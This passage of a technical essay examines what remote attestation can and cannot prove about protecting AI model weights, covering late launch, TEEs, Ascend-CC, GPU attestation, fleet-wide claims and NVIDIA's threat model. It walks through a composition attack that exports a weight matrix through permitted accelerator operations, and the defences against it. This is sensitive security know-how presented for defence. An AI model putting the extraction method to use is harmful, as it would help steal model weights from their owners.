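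A weight key is a lot like a password, so the part of the loader that handles it could run in such a session, but the weights themselves are a poor fit. Flicker protects 64 KB of memory by default, and although a program can extend this, a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, about 244,000 times as much. The rest of the machine also stops while the session runs, but an inference server has to answer users continuously. Once the session ended and an ordinary driver copied the plaintext to an unprotected GPU, the kernel could read it again. Late launch can therefore support a narrow claim about the code that handles the *key*, but does little to support one that covers the weights.

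An owner could instead late-launch a hypervisor and leave it running. *Trust and Trusted Computing Platforms* (Fisher, McCune and Andrews, 2011) reports that a late launch leaves fewer than ten measurements to check, compared with hundreds or thousands for a chain from power-on. That makes the verifier's job much easier, but a few measurements can still cover a lot of code. McCune and colleagues estimated that launching the Xen hypervisor would add almost 50,000 lines to the trusted computing base, plus potentially millions for the operating system that manages it. The attack on tboot showed that a late-launched program can also depend on memory that the processor never measured.

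TEEs last longer than a Flicker session, so they suit inference better, but a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine leaves the guest's kernel in the trusted computing base. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes SCONE, a platform that isolates individual services instead and so has a smaller trusted computing base.

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) goes further and trusts nothing on the host. The researchers, working at Huawei, modified the firmware of the company's Ascend 910A AI accelerator. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. In tests with inputs of 2,000 tokens, this slowed a small language model by 0.91% and one with 8 billion parameters by 0.028%. The paper describes the trusted computing base as "only the NPU itself" (a neural processing unit, another name for an AI accelerator), but the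 accelerator boots its own minimal Linux kernel, so a claim about this design still covers a kernel. The manufacturer fixes that kernel, and the host's administrator can't replace it.

### Widening to more code and more time

An owner who wants to add the inference engine to a claim about the boot chain must measure and record the engine and everything between it and the kernel. According to Fisher and colleagues, the chain breaks if any program runs before it has been measured or reads an unmeasured configuration file. Venice's evidence fell short because it stopped at a router in front of the software that held the weights.

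Measuring the engine doesn't by itself identify the weights it runs. *NPU attestation*, a personal note about AI chips in Windows laptops, lists what its author would want from a quote: the chip and its firmware, the driver, the model, the program that prepares the input, and a signature that binds them together. The author thinks current systems do well on the chip and the driver, partly cover the model, and essentially lack the rest. The note proposes that the chip's firmware hash the weights as it loads them and extend a PCR with the hash. This would catch a swapped model but would help less against theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

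The time a claim covers is hard to widen because a quote describes a single moment, but two quotes can support a claim about the period between them. Suppose the example server signs a register value of 89 at 11:50 and again at 12:10, and the TPM's reset count is the same both times. Software can't reset this register without raising the count, and extending it would change the value. So, if the TPM works correctly and nobody has tampered with its connection, the register held 89 for the whole twenty minutes and no new measurements were added to it.

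The code in memory may still have changed. Fisher and colleagues warn that measurement can't detect a change that an attacker reverses before the next measurement. *Control-flow attestation* tries to fill this gap by recording the path a program took as it ran, not just which program the machine loaded. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards this for programs that run partly on a CPU and partly on a GPU. A program could still follow the correct path while someone read the weights from outside it.

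### From the CPU to the GPU, and from one server to many

In EnclaveX, the CPU and GPU are both attested, but "attested" means something different for each. The CPU signs measurements of what the virtual machine booted. NVIDIA's GPU attestation lets the verifier confirm that the GPU is a real Hopper chip (the generation that includes the H100) in its protected mode, but it doesn't identify the programs that the GPU later runs.

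The verifier must also establish that both pieces of evidence come from the same server. Chuang and colleagues showed that this was not guaranteed when they passed off a GPU from another computer as their own. *PRA-TLS* describes a test for two TEEs on one machine. Each TEE derives a secret key from the machine's hardware. One encrypts the nonce with its key, and the other can decrypt it only if it derived the same key, so evidence from another machine fails the test. A CPU and a separate GPU would need a shared secret to use this test.

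Existing designs tend to make trust in the GPU's evidence depend on the CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected clusters, puts the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine, with the CPU as the "trust anchor". The verifier checks one report instead of two, but anyone who can forge the CPU's evidence can probably also get a false statement about the GPU accepted.

The claim that only approved code handles plaintext weights is harder to support for a fleet than for one server, because "only" covers every machine that has the plaintext weights. Suppose the owner has 100 servers and all of them produce good quotes. If a researcher's workstation still has an old decrypted copy, the claim is false, but attestation doesn't reveal this because the workstation never sends a quote.

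The owner can fix this by making the key service the subject of the claim: "since 3 March, the key service has released the weight key only to machines whose evidence passed." The service's release log can support that claim. To make the original, wider claim, the owner must also show two things that no quote contains: that the key never existed anywhere else, and that no plaintext copy predates the key service, for instance on the cluster that trained the model.

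### From "this code" to "this code doesn't leak"

Most people who rely on an attestation claim care about what the code does, and researchers have long tried to attest to that directly. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, traces the idea to two proposals. Haldar and colleagues suggested that a trusted virtual machine could run a program and attest to its high-level properties. Sadeghi and Stüble argued that verifiers care about properties rather than which program has them.

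But somebody has to establish that the property holds. In most such schemes, a certifier inspects a set of acceptable configurations, and the machine then proves that it runs one of them without revealing which. This moves the inspection to the certifier, who may not have access to proprietary code. Another approach, *proof-carrying code*, packages a program with a mathematical proof that anyone can check without trusting the program's author. But the checker needs the program, and the proofs can cover only properties that their logic can express, such as memory safety. *Attestable Audit* aims to certify any property that a program can compute, without disclosing the code. An owner would still have to express "doesn't leak weights" as a check that a program can carry out.

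#### Composition attacks

That check is hard to write because a sequence of operations can leak data even when no single operation does. Thiergart and colleagues describe *composition attacks*, in which a compromised host exports data by combining operations that the accelerator is allowed to run.

A neural network layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. For example, let *W* have the rows (2, 5) and (7, 1). Suppose the host may ask the accelerator to multiply a matrix by an input and to copy a result to the host, since inference needs both operations.

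| Input chosen by the host | Result of the multiplication | What the host has learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (2, 7) | The first column of *W* |
| (0, 1) | (5, 1) | The second column of *W* |

Two multiplications and two copies export an entire two-column matrix, and a matrix with 4,096 columns takes 4,096 of each. Every operation has a valid signature and a correct hash, so a quote that lists them would show nothing wrong.

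Dhar and colleagues designed a defence that fixes the order:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the programs for the individual operations, and computes an authentication code over the programs in their proper order.
2. The host loads the encrypted model and queues up the tasks.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to the model's memory and to the queue.
4. The accelerator checks that the queued tasks point to the right programs in the right order.
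5. If everything matches, the accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the tasks. It encrypts the result before the host can copy it.

The host can no longer stop after one layer or insert an extra copy, but the accelerator has only checked that the sequence is the approved one. If the approved sequence itself leaks data, it still passes the check. Dhar and colleagues also leave side channels out of scope.

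Thiergart and colleagues suggest either this kind of sequence check or *fused kernels*, which are single accelerator programs that combine many operations so that the host cannot arrange them. Developers could adopt fused kernels without waiting for chip makers, but somebody would have to verify that the kernels don't leak, alone or in combination. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether either method is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals. The last looks especially difficult because researchers choose inputs and read out intermediate results, much as the attacker in the table does.

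Perhaps for this reason, the draft also caps outbound bandwidth, which supports a different claim, that no more than a certain amount of data can leave in a given time. At an invented rate of 10 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte model would take just over three years to leave. The claim holds whatever the code does, as long as the hardware enforces the cap and, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. A 32-byte decryption key would leave in about three milliseconds, so the cap would barely slow an attacker who already had a copy of the encrypted file. The narrow claim about key-handling code, which late launch can support, is therefore more useful than it first appears.

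### NVIDIA's version of the claim

NVIDIA publishes an unusually explicit list of what its protected mode does and does not protect against. It says the mode protects against a host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, an attacker who takes unencrypted weights off a disk, someone who extracts keys from a virtual machine's usual secret storage, and standard debugging tools. The right-hand columns of the table use the six parts to examine the exclusions from the weight owner's point of view.

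| What NVIDIA excludes | Part of the claim it limits | Consequence for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable inference code | Property asserted | An intruder in the engine can copy them |
| An application that logs users' data | Property asserted | Little, since the danger is to users' prompts |
| A malicious virtual machine image from the model provider | Property asserted | Little if the provider owns the weights, since the danger is to the customer's data |
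| A compromised attestation or key-release administrator | Source of the reference value | The administrator can approve malicious software, which then gets the key |
| Side channels and physical attack | Attacker resisted | A technician with a probe may be able to get the keys or the weights |
| An operator who switches the machine off | Property asserted | They stay secret but become unavailable |

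NVIDIA includes data-centre staff among the people who shouldn't be able to see the weights, but only "through normal platform control". The claim covers a technician who logs in with administrative tools, but not one who attaches an interposer to the memory, because that's a physical attack. A customer who remembered only that data-centre staff can't see the weights would have misunderstood the claim.

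*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the combination of Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's protected mode more broadly, as protecting the weights "the entire time" they are on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between them. It lists the places where the weights are protected but, unlike NVIDIA's description, doesn't list attackers. Both descriptions can be accurate for the same machine, but only NVIDIA's helps an owner decide whether to put the machine in a building that someone else controls.

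NVIDIA has the model owner define the approved measurements, while a separate key-release authority maintains these reference values and applies the policy. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on the values without reading each other's source code, but that high-assurance deployments may still need source reviews, outside audits or reproducible builds. Those steps would move the claim from identifying the code towards showing that it doesn't leak the weights.

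### What the narrow claim still catches

After the claim is narrowed in all six ways, the owner of the example server can say only that some numbers in June equal some numbers in March, so it is fair to ask why anyone should check.

If an attacker installs the altered kernel in April, the key service still withholds the weight key at the next reboot, as it would with a supplier's reference value. The check also detects an old kernel with a known vulnerability or a quote from a different TPM. The wide and narrow claims differ on attacks made before 3 March or during an update, and the narrow wording at least makes clear that those attacks need another defence.

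An attacker who avoids the alarm by staying in the engine's memory loses that foothold when the server restarts. If the owner reboots every week to install a new engine, the attacker has to break in again each time. The attacker may still steal the weights on the first day, so weekly reboots are much better at preventing long-term access to the server than quick theft of the weights.

The alarm is less useful the more often it goes off for innocent reasons. Fisher and colleagues think that measuring everything from power-on is most valuable on systems with a narrow, well-defined job, such as a gateway for a private network. A server that boots a fixed image and runs one inference engine is much closer to that than a general-purpose computer is. If its boot measurements change only on days with a scheduled update, a mismatch on any other day is a good reason to take the server out of service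 and inspect the disk.
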